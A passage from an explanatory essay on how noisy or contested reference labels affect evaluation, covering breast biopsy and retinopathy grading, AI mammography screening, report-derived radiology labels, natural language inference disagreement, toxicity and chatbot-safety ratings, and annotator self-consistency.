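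Even a very noisy test can rank models quite well. Guo rescored all 103 models in the study on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only categories that ReImageNet's annotators had found. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's score rose by only one point, because it gained points for correct answers that had been marked wrong but lost points for naming objects that were not in the image.

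## Medical images labelled by specialists

Many of ImageNet's errors came from annotators who lacked the knowledge the task required. Medical datasets often get their labels from doctors with years of training in recognising what they label. Doctors agree well on advanced disease but much less on early and borderline disease, which screening is meant to catch.

### Pathologists reading breast biopsies

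Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope to decide whether it is cancerous, and other doctors usually treat their diagnosis as the truth. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed one of four sets of 60 breast biopsies (240 in all), working from one slide per biopsy.

Three internationally recognised breast pathologists supplied the reference diagnoses. They read all 240 biopsies independently. All three agreed on 180, and they settled the rest by discussion over four full-day meetings. The four diagnostic categories, from least to most serious, are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancerous cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

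| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time. Agreement in everyday practice is probably higher, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but only 4 to 10% of ordinary breast biopsies. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, and those who read fewer than five agreed 72% of the time. Reading more cases seems to help a little, whereas length of service made no difference for passport officers.

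The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the panel on 79% of the diagnoses they felt confident about and 60% of the others. But they felt confident about most of their diagnoses, so those diagnoses still accounted for about 70% of the disagreements. Asking whether they wanted a second opinion was a better way to find the disagreements. They wanted one for 36% of the cases, which contained slightly more than half of the disagreements.

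Pathologists also do not always repeat their own diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread their own cases after six months. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. These figures are close to the rates of agreement with the panel, so much of the disagreement over atypia may come from cases that the same pathologist could diagnose differently on another reading.

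The panel's diagnoses are also opinions. Its members' initial diagnoses matched the final ones only 90.3% of the time, and there is no evidence that the panel predicts patients' outcomes better than the 115 participants do. For 17 biopsies where the panel had initially disagreed, its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' most common diagnosis for those 17 hardly changed the results.

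### Eye doctors and adjudication

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The early signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared a majority vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

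Adjudication changed 113 of the majority grades, or about 6%, 97 of them to a more serious grade. Of the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild disease, the majority vote had classed 58 as healthy. Specialists working alone tended to overlook small signs of disease, so the errors in the vote were largely systematic.

Working alone, the specialists detected between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. (Doctors call this share sensitivity, which is different from the d′ used for face matching.) Their majority vote detected 88%, and adjudication found the remaining 25 of the 210 cases. Discussion allows a specialist who alone spots something to point it out to colleagues who would otherwise outvote them.

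The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so they never revisited a mistake that all three had made. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1.2% of cases, and more if the same cases were hard for everyone. The specialists' scores are also slightly inflated, because they helped set the standard by which they were judged. Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the adjudication each detected 75 to 76% of cases, and their majority vote detected 84%.

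A retina specialist then examined the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the adjudicated grades, and gave a reason for each. The three most common were:

- **Missed microaneurysms (69 photographs).** In 63 of these, the adjudicated grade was more serious than the vote.
- **Artefacts (39).** Most of these were probably dust or marks on the lens that looked like disease. In 33 of them, the adjudicated grade was less serious. The same mark can appear in many photographs and mislead several doctors each time.
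- **Microaneurysm or haemorrhage (30).** A small bleed can raise the grade from mild to moderate. Here adjudication raised the grade in 16 cases and lowered it in 14, so these errors largely cancelled out.

Adjudication also changed how good Google's grading software appeared to be. The table gives its AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Reference grades | Original software | Same software, sharper images | Final software |
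|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of retina specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The majority vote made the original software look better than it was and the total improvement look smaller. The difference was larger for detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than one point when measured against the majority vote. This is probably because a microaneurysm covers a pixel or less in the original images and about seven pixels in the sharper ones, so the software could now detect microaneurysms that most of the specialists had missed, and was penalized for doing so. A developer who had only the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

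Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22% of their development images. They trained the software on ordinary grades and used the 3,737 adjudicated images to choose its settings. The final software performed about as well as an individual specialist. The researchers attribute much of this performance to the small adjudicated set, but the final software also had more training data, a newer network and sharper images, and the published results don't separate these effects.

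Adjudication can't supply information that the photograph lacks. Diagnosing macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, generally requires a stereoscopic photograph or a scan of the retina's layers. The specialists had neither, so they looked for fatty deposits near the centre instead. This method misses swelling in eyes without deposits, even when the specialists agree perfectly. Some of them also counted deposits up to twice as far out as others did. Adjudication settled on one rule for the test images, but the images used to choose the software's settings followed the wider rule, so "macular oedema" meant different things in the two sets.

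### From one reader to the patient's outcome

Medical researchers can choose among several reference standards, and the more expensive ones generally depend less on one person's opinion of an image.

| Reference standard | What it costs | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | One reading per image | The reader's slips, habits and gaps in knowledge |
| Majority vote | Three or more readings per image | Anything most readers miss, even if one of them sees it |
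| Adjudicated panel | Several readings, plus meetings of senior specialists | Anything all the readers miss, and anything the image doesn't show |
| More definitive test, such as a biopsy | A procedure that may be unpleasant or risky for the patient | Disease in people who never have the test, and mistakes in reading it |
| The patient's later outcome | Years of follow-up, usually of many patients | Disease that never came to light, and disease that began after the image |

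A biopsy is better evidence of cancer than a mammogram, but doctors only take one if something looks suspicious. This is a problem for researchers who run new software on old mammograms, because the software may flag a tumour that the radiologists missed and nobody biopsied. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* counts a woman as having had cancer if a biopsy confirmed it at screening or within the next 24 months. If the software flags a slow-growing tumour that isn't found for another three years, the flag counts as a false alarm. To allow for this, the researchers also ran an analysis that included cancers found at the next screening and up to seven years later.

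Judging readings by later diagnoses can also make radiologists look less accurate than they were. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been missed, 19 had shown only minimal signs, and 19 had not been visible at all. Counting all 46 as reading errors would blame radiologists for tumours they could not have seen, which may not yet have existed.

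### Labels taken from radiology reports

The largest collections of medical scans usually rely on the cheapest standard in the table. A radiologist has already written a report on each scan, so developers use software to turn the reports into labels. The public chest X-ray collections CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000) got most of their labels this way. The labels contain the radiologist's errors and any the software makes in reading the report. Later checks of another large collection, ChestXray14, found its labels considerably less accurate than its makers had first reported, according to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*.

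Language models can now find many of the extraction errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for mentions of 18 abnormalities. The model's labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Agreement was much poorer than that average for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), at 79.4% with a kappa of only 0.31. This category accounts for almost a third of all disagreements. Some reports mentioned lymph nodes only a few millimetres across, and the existing label treated them as enlarged. Doctors use enlarged nodes to judge how far a lung cancer has spread, so software trained on these labels could learn to misjudge an important sign.

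Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements against the text of the reports. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 clear-cut cases about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other findings. Automatically replacing the old labels with GPT-5.4's would therefore have corrected most of the disputed labels but introduced errors in about a quarter of those about other findings. Taking the majority vote of three language models gave slightly better labels than GPT-5.4 alone. Neither the models nor the reviewers looked at the images, so these results don't show whether the original radiologist read the scan correctly.

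A label correctly extracted from a report can still differ from what a radiologist would say on seeing the image alone. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected 650 chest X-rays with their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports and the reports without the images, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. A range of AI models ranked differently depending on which set of labels was used to score them, and for some conditions the best model by one set did badly by the other.

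The difference arises partly because the radiologist who writes a report often knows the patient's history. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may report pneumonia, whereas one who sees only the X-ray may note a cloudy patch. Labels based on the image alone are a fairer test of what software can detect, though labels taken from reports may better reflect what is wrong with the patient. Fytas and colleagues argue that researchers should choose between them based on how doctors will use the software.

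Relabelling the images wouldn't settle every case either. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and disagreed most often with those for pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around a lung). Both conditions can be hard to see on a frontal X-ray, so part of the apparent label error is ordinary disagreement among readers. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how five radiologists labelled the 500 cases in CheXpert's test set. All five marked atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) as present in 32 cases and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the test set.

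### When a new panel rescores the annotators

Reference labels also determine whether people appear to use AI advice well. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this with 51 Hungarian high-school students who had no medical training. The students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, once with help from software and once without, at least 28 days apart. About half had the help first. In the session with help, they gave their own answer, saw the software's, then gave a final answer.

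The X-rays came from a public repository, where 25 of the knees were graded as healthy and 25 as arthritic. The software had been trained on other labels from the same repository. Baltay and colleagues chose X-rays on which the software matched the repository's labels 70% of the time, so that the students would get both good and bad advice.

One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the repository's labels or the software's answers. They discussed the cases where they disagreed about whether the knee was healthy or arthritic. They finally graded 23 of the 50 knees as doubtful, which is between healthy and arthritic, and the researchers left these out of the main comparison.

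| Reference standard | X-rays scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain was statistically significant by the repository's labels but not by the panel's in the main analysis. Most of this change came from dropping the 23 doubtful knees. When the researchers applied the repository's labels to the remaining 27 X-rays, the gain was about as small as with the panel's labels, and also not significant. The software had helped most on the doubtful knees, where it changed 116 answers to match the repository's labels and 26 to contradict them. On those knees, the students may have moved closer to the repository's way of labelling without learning anything about arthritis.

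Baltay and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which software trained on a repository's labels learns to repeat their omissions. If an arthritic knee is labelled healthy and the software classifies it the same way, the study would count annotators as right when they accept the software's answer and wrong when they correctly doubt it. It would then overstate the software's benefit and hide automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

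This happened with two of the X-rays. The repository and the software had both called the knees healthy, but the panel found arthritis in both. With the software's help, the 51 students made 102 final decisions about these knees, accepting its answer in 51 and overruling it in 51. The decisions to accept were right by the repository's labels and wrong by the panel's grades, and the reverse was true of the decisions to overrule.

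The study doesn't show that this is common. On three other X-rays labelled healthy in the repository, the software found arthritis and the panel agreed. Using the panel's labels instead of the repository's changed 101 decisions to accept the software's answer on these X-rays from wrong to right. Overall, the software was no more likely to match the repository's label on X-rays where the panel disagreed with that label than on the others.

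It is also unclear whether the panel was any closer to the truth. Before the discussion, the kappa for agreement among its members was only 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on whether the knee was healthy or arthritic. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository did, so they may just have had a lower threshold for diagnosing arthritis. Still, the results show that two sets of expert labels can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions.

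### Judging mammography by the cancers that appear

A large Swedish trial avoided this problem by waiting to see which women were diagnosed with cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

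ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives researchers' counts of the cancers that doctors found at screening and those discovered in the following two years.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
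| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

This comparison measured accuracy by whether the women turned out to have cancer, not by any radiologist's opinion of the mammogram. When the screening radiologists suspected cancer, further tests confirmed it or ruled it out. A cancer they missed counted as an error if it appeared within two years. If the researchers had treated the verdict of two radiologists as the truth, the standard group would have scored 100% by definition, and any tumour that only the AI spotted would have counted as a false alarm. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers.

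People still had to read the biopsies. The improvement held for invasive cancer, the diagnosis the American pathologists agreed on most, but not for cancer in situ. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the additional detections did not come from calling many more women back.

The difference between 73.8% and 80.5% is hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the additional cancers were therefore probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within that time, although chance may account for some of the gap. Such cancers raise the share found at screening because they are counted only when screening finds them. *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test*, a study of bowel cancer screening, shows how large this effect can be. Over two years, the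 usual formula gave a detection rate of 80.3%, compared with 71.5% by a method that estimates how many cancers would have appeared without screening.

The Swedish trial had 420 known cancers in the group screened with AI and 355 in the group screened without it. If none of the 65 extra cancers would have appeared within two years, leaving them out lowers the AI group's detection rate to 76.9%, about three points above the standard group's. Finding slow-growing cancers early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed, and two years of follow-up can't show which. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes.

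The rate of interval cancers avoids the difficulty, since it counts only cancers that did appear. It was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main aim of showing that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse by this measure. Among the 106,000 women, there were only 175 interval cancers, too few to establish that AI reduces the rate.

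## Judgements of meaning and offence on which people disagree

In the Swedish trial, researchers could check radiologists' verdicts against the cancers that later appeared. No later event can show whether a comment was toxic, or whether a reader should infer one sentence from another. The label for such an item records what some people thought of it. When they disagree, developers usually take the majority vote and discard the other answers.

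### Whether one sentence follows from another

In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The annotator assumes the premise is true and decides whether the hypothesis is then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Researchers have long used such pairs to test how well software understands language. Under the usual working definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer from it that the hypothesis is most likely true.

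Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, describe an early argument about defining a correct inference as what a typical reader would infer. Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules, such as how much world knowledge a reader may use. Manning replied that annotators should judge naturally, because software should model the inferences people make in practice. The makers of the large datasets mostly followed Manning. This definition gives a single answer only if readers mostly infer the same things, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether they do.

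They took about 500 pairs from five datasets and had 50 people on Mechanical Turk rate each one on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they dropped unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each. For each pair, they set ten judgements aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model assumed a single cluster of judgements, as one would expect if everyone had the same answer in mind and differed only by random error. The other could use more clusters if the data supported them. If an extra cluster were a fluke, the model that included it should have predicted the ten held-out judgements less well.

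Where the two models differed, the one with more clusters usually predicted better. In about a fifth of the pairs, a second cluster had more than 20% of the weight. Some of these splits came from disagreement about what a word meant, such as whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. One cluster was enough for most pairs, so people agree more often than the paper's title might suggest.

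A second cluster is evidence that some new raters will give the minority's answer too. It doesn't prove that the answer is sensible, since people who misread the instructions in the same way would also form a cluster.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters split because they lacked context and each imagined a different scene. They showed raters two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence, and found that disagreement rose with the amount of context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people who saw only the words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal divided, with one group leaning towards "contradiction" and a smaller one towards "neutral".

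Long texts also tire raters, which makes their ratings vary more. But fatigue shouldn't split ratings into separate clusters, and the evidence for such clusters grew from words to sentences. That evidence did not grow significantly from sentences to paragraphs, so fatigue could explain much of the rise in variance between those two lengths.

### A hundred labels for one item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI. Most of its inference pairs come from two popular test collections, SNLI and MNLI, in which five annotators had labelled each pair. Nie and colleagues selected the pairs where only three of the five had chosen the majority label. These contested pairs make up about 15% of each collection, so the results do not represent either collection as a whole.

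One premise describes someone gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that this person is using it to fall to safety. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the reference label became entailment. The 100 new annotators split evenly between the same two labels. Both answers are easy to defend, because a parachute usually brings people down safely, but somebody gliding at sunrise may be doing it for fun and in no danger.

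If the population is split evenly, a panel of five will return "entailment" half the time and "neutral" the other half. The reference label for this pair is then decided by chance, and a system that answers "neutral" loses a point even though half the population would agree with it.

Another item shows a different problem, an unrepresentative panel. The premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If only 7% of people favour entailment, the chance that three or more of five will choose it is about 0.3%. That is rare, but Nie and colleagues had picked close votes out of some 20,000 pairs, and a selection like that will include some unrepresentative panels. In this case, adding annotators replaced a poor label with a better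 one, as textbooks say it should.

The new majority differed from the old label for 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement. Annotators had to pass a test on five pairs that nearly everybody labels the same way, and about 40% of those who took it failed. The researchers also mixed such pairs in with the real ones and blocked anyone who labelled fewer than 75% of these test pairs correctly.

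To see whether the splits would persist, Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 people for a sample of 200 items from each collection. The new panel's proportions were close to the first panel's. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the two panels were about 0.06 apart for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. The language models the researchers tested were 0.22 or more from the human proportions.

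The second panel also gives an estimate of how well people would score on these tests. The table compares the panel's majority vote with RoBERTa-large, the best model of the time.

| | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new majority | MNLI, old labels | MNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Majority of the second panel | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |

The model had caught up with the combined judgement of a hundred people when scored against the old MNLI labels, but was more than 20 points behind them when scored against the new ones. The comparison slightly favours the people, because both panels came from the same website and passed the same screening, and the panel judged only a sample of the items. Still, a developer who looked only at the old labels could have concluded that software had reached human level on the hardest pairs, when those labels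 were too arbitrary to show the difference.

Across the collections, the models were right on about 90% of the pairs that people agreed on most, but on just over half of the pairs that people agreed on least. Nie and colleagues therefore doubt that trying to gain the last few points of accuracy on such benchmarks is worthwhile.

### Separating mistakes from defensible readings

A 93 to 7 split might mean that seven people saw something the others missed, or that seven people clicked the wrong button. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to tell these apart by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators, all trained in computational linguistics or studying it, worked on 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI. They did so in two rounds:

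1. Each annotator gave every pair one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

A label counts as an error only when none of the people who gave it still accept their own explanation for it, so disagreement between annotators alone doesn't make a label wrong.

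In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and in the second round all four annotators rejected that annotator's explanation, including the one who wrote it. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted this. The fourth chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. That annotator later rejected the explanation, so the rule counts contradiction as an error, although two of the other annotators found the explanation reasonable.

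The four annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 different labels, counting each label once per pair. Of these, 129 (15%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and only 6% for neutral. After the errors were removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each. So both explanations of disagreement are right about part of the data, since some labels were mistakes that the annotators who gave them later rejected, and many pairs still had more than one defensible label.

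Under this rule, popular labels are more likely to survive than rare ones, because a label is kept if even one of the annotators who gave it stands by it. Annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. If they did so independently, a label that one person had given would fail 11% of the time, while a label that all four had given would fail about once in 6,000 times. Annotators had also read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have given in to the majority when their first reading was fine.

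Even so, unpopular labels were often not errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least chosen, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator who had given the label stood by it a month later. Ranking the labels by how many of their explanations the other three annotators accepted worked better and found 47 errors. GPT-4, when also given the explanations, found 46.

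Annotators' explanations also show what they disagree about. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, found that annotators often answer different questions about the same pair. In the newspaper example, one annotator compared two prices, while two others asked whether the text ruled out a higher price. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who reason in the same way nearly always choose the same label. If so, clearer instructions about which question to answer might resolve many of the disagreements, though this would mean telling people how to read the text.

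Chew and colleagues applied their measurement model to the VariErr labels and found signs of difficult items, stable personal tendencies and momentary noise. In the usual version of the model, an error is a departure from one true label shared by all annotators. The researchers also offer a version in which an error is a departure from the annotator's own "true" label, and a test of which version fits a given task better.

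### Who finds a comment toxic

Judgements of offensive language also vary with people's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearwords, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. Five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The last five contained swearwords but insulted nobody. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

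The table gives the correlation between some of these attitudes and a person's average rating of the five anti-Black posts.

| Attitude or politics | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality, resenting minorities) | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
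| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

These are large effects for this kind of research. A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation between people in how racist they found the posts. Part of the correlation follows almost by definition, because someone who shares the resentment in a post is unlikely to call it racist. That is itself a reason to worry about the labels, since they then record whether the annotator agrees with the post.

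Ratings varied less with demographic identity than with belief. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. The standardised difference was 0.30, so a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. Women gave higher ratings than men by a similar margin. Panels balanced only by race and gender could therefore still produce quite different labels.

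The correlations were weaker for the other posts. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive (0.25), as did conservatives (0.17). Ratings of the African American English posts hardly depended on attitudes. The correlation between holding racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist was 0.09. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find these posts more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference.

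The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so the researchers ran a second with 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. The pattern for anti-Black posts was the same, but the estimates come from a different statistical model and can't be compared with the correlations above. This time conservatives did rate the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, which may be part of the reason.

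Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial system for detecting toxic comments. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot. Both correlations are low, so Perspective didn't match either group well.

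### Chatbot replies rated for safety

Developers also need people to judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 ratings, about 60% of them "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

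Staff experts who write the guidelines for such ratings had also labelled the conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Because the disagreement runs mostly in one direction, a larger crowd would not remove it. Training a chatbot on the crowd's majority labels would make it more permissive than training it on the experts' labels.

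It is hard to say which label is right without knowing what the label is for. If "safe" means a reply complies with the company's policy, the experts were better placed to judge because they know the policy, and the crowd often missed violations. If it means ordinary users would find the reply acceptable, the experts were too strict.

Some of the disagreement among raters may come from how the researchers combined their answers. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as rating the whole conversation unsafe. If a rater answered "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions, about 15% of harmless conversations would be counted as unsafe for that rater.

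Agreement among raters of the same ethnicity also varied from group to group, but the ranking depended on the statistic used. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one statistic, and white raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness and badly designed questions.

### The same person on another day

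All these studies compare different people, and most asked each person only once, which leaves the cause of a disagreement unclear. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a reply safe and 40 call it unsafe. There may be two camps whose members would give the same answer every time, or everyone may be equally unsure, with a 60% chance of saying "safe" on any given day. Adding annotators wouldn't show which is true, because a second panel of 100 would split about 60 to 40 in either case.

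Asking the same people again would show whether a 60/40 split comes from fixed opinions or from wavering. People with fixed opinions would all repeat their answer, but if each person had a 60% chance of giving one answer and a 40% chance of giving the other, only 52% would repeat theirs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The persistent splits in ChaosNLI could therefore come from wavering. Wavering alone can't explain the toxicity ratings, because momentary doubt wouldn't correlate with people's politics.

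Annotators are rarely asked to label the same item twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that its authors knew of no hate-speech dataset whose makers had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves. VariErr, a natural language inference dataset, gives a rough idea of how consistent annotators are. After a month or more, its annotators declined to endorse 221 of their own 1,933 explanations, though reading other people's reasons may have changed some minds.

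Self-agreement can be much lower on a more interpretive task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert was fairly consistent about where segments began (Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.73) but much less consistent about their labels (0.17 to 0.29), despite having invented the categories.

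In two of the myths, the expert tended to assign much the same roles in the same order as before, but start each one a step earlier or later. The expert seems to have been unsure where one role ended and the next began.

Shvets also had three AI models do the task ten times each, found their labels more stable, and suggests that labels that change while the boundaries stay the same could help to identify genuine human work. One expert is too few to support that, particularly as the models' runs followed each other closely while the expert's were months apart. However, if one person can differ this much from their own earlier labels, two people who differ by the same amount may not hold different views.

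### Whether to remove disagreement, keep it or rule on it

Some researchers treat disagreement as a fault in the labelling that clearer guidelines and training should remove. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a case where this worked. Its annotators in Myanmar knew the country's politics but were not specialists in hate speech. They labelled posts independently, discussed the results, and then labelled more. By the fourth round, average agreement within pairs had risen from 68.75% to 93%. VariErr also supports this view, because its annotators judged 15% of their own labels to be mistakes.

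Their opponents reply that agreement can rise without the labels getting any better. When hateful posts are rare, raw agreement is high anyway, a problem noted in the Myanmar study. A small team may also develop shared habits that aren't in the written guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed on 62% of items. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have needed more training, or the other two may have grown used to each other's judgements.

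Agreement can also come from choosing people who think alike. Sap and colleagues note that the makers of some hate-speech datasets recruited annotators for their liberal views. Pay can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because an honest but unusual one may cost them money. Even the ChaosNLI instructions warned people that a low accuracy score could disqualify them, although the task was meant to collect their opinions.

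Annotators can still disagree when they have a definition to follow. Sap and colleagues cite *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross and colleagues, 2017) as evidence of this. In that study, six people rated 469 German tweets about refugees, and their agreement was very low.

The rival view is that disagreement is information that a dataset should keep. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one answer can be right. Chew and colleagues cite Aroyo and Welty (2015) for the similar view that annotators often differ because the material is ambiguous. In practice, the label for the parachute pair would become "50% entailment, 50% neutral", and a good system would predict those proportions. Systems don't learn to do this from majority labels. On the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, every model's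 predicted probabilities were slightly further from the human proportions than a guess of one third for each answer.

Munir and colleagues make the broadest case for this view. They argue that statistical methods for cleaning labels wrongly treat minority perspectives as errors, and that insisting on a single truth is a choice about whose knowledge counts. Their review gathers many examples, but it can't show how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset comes from differing perspectives and how much from annotators' inattention.

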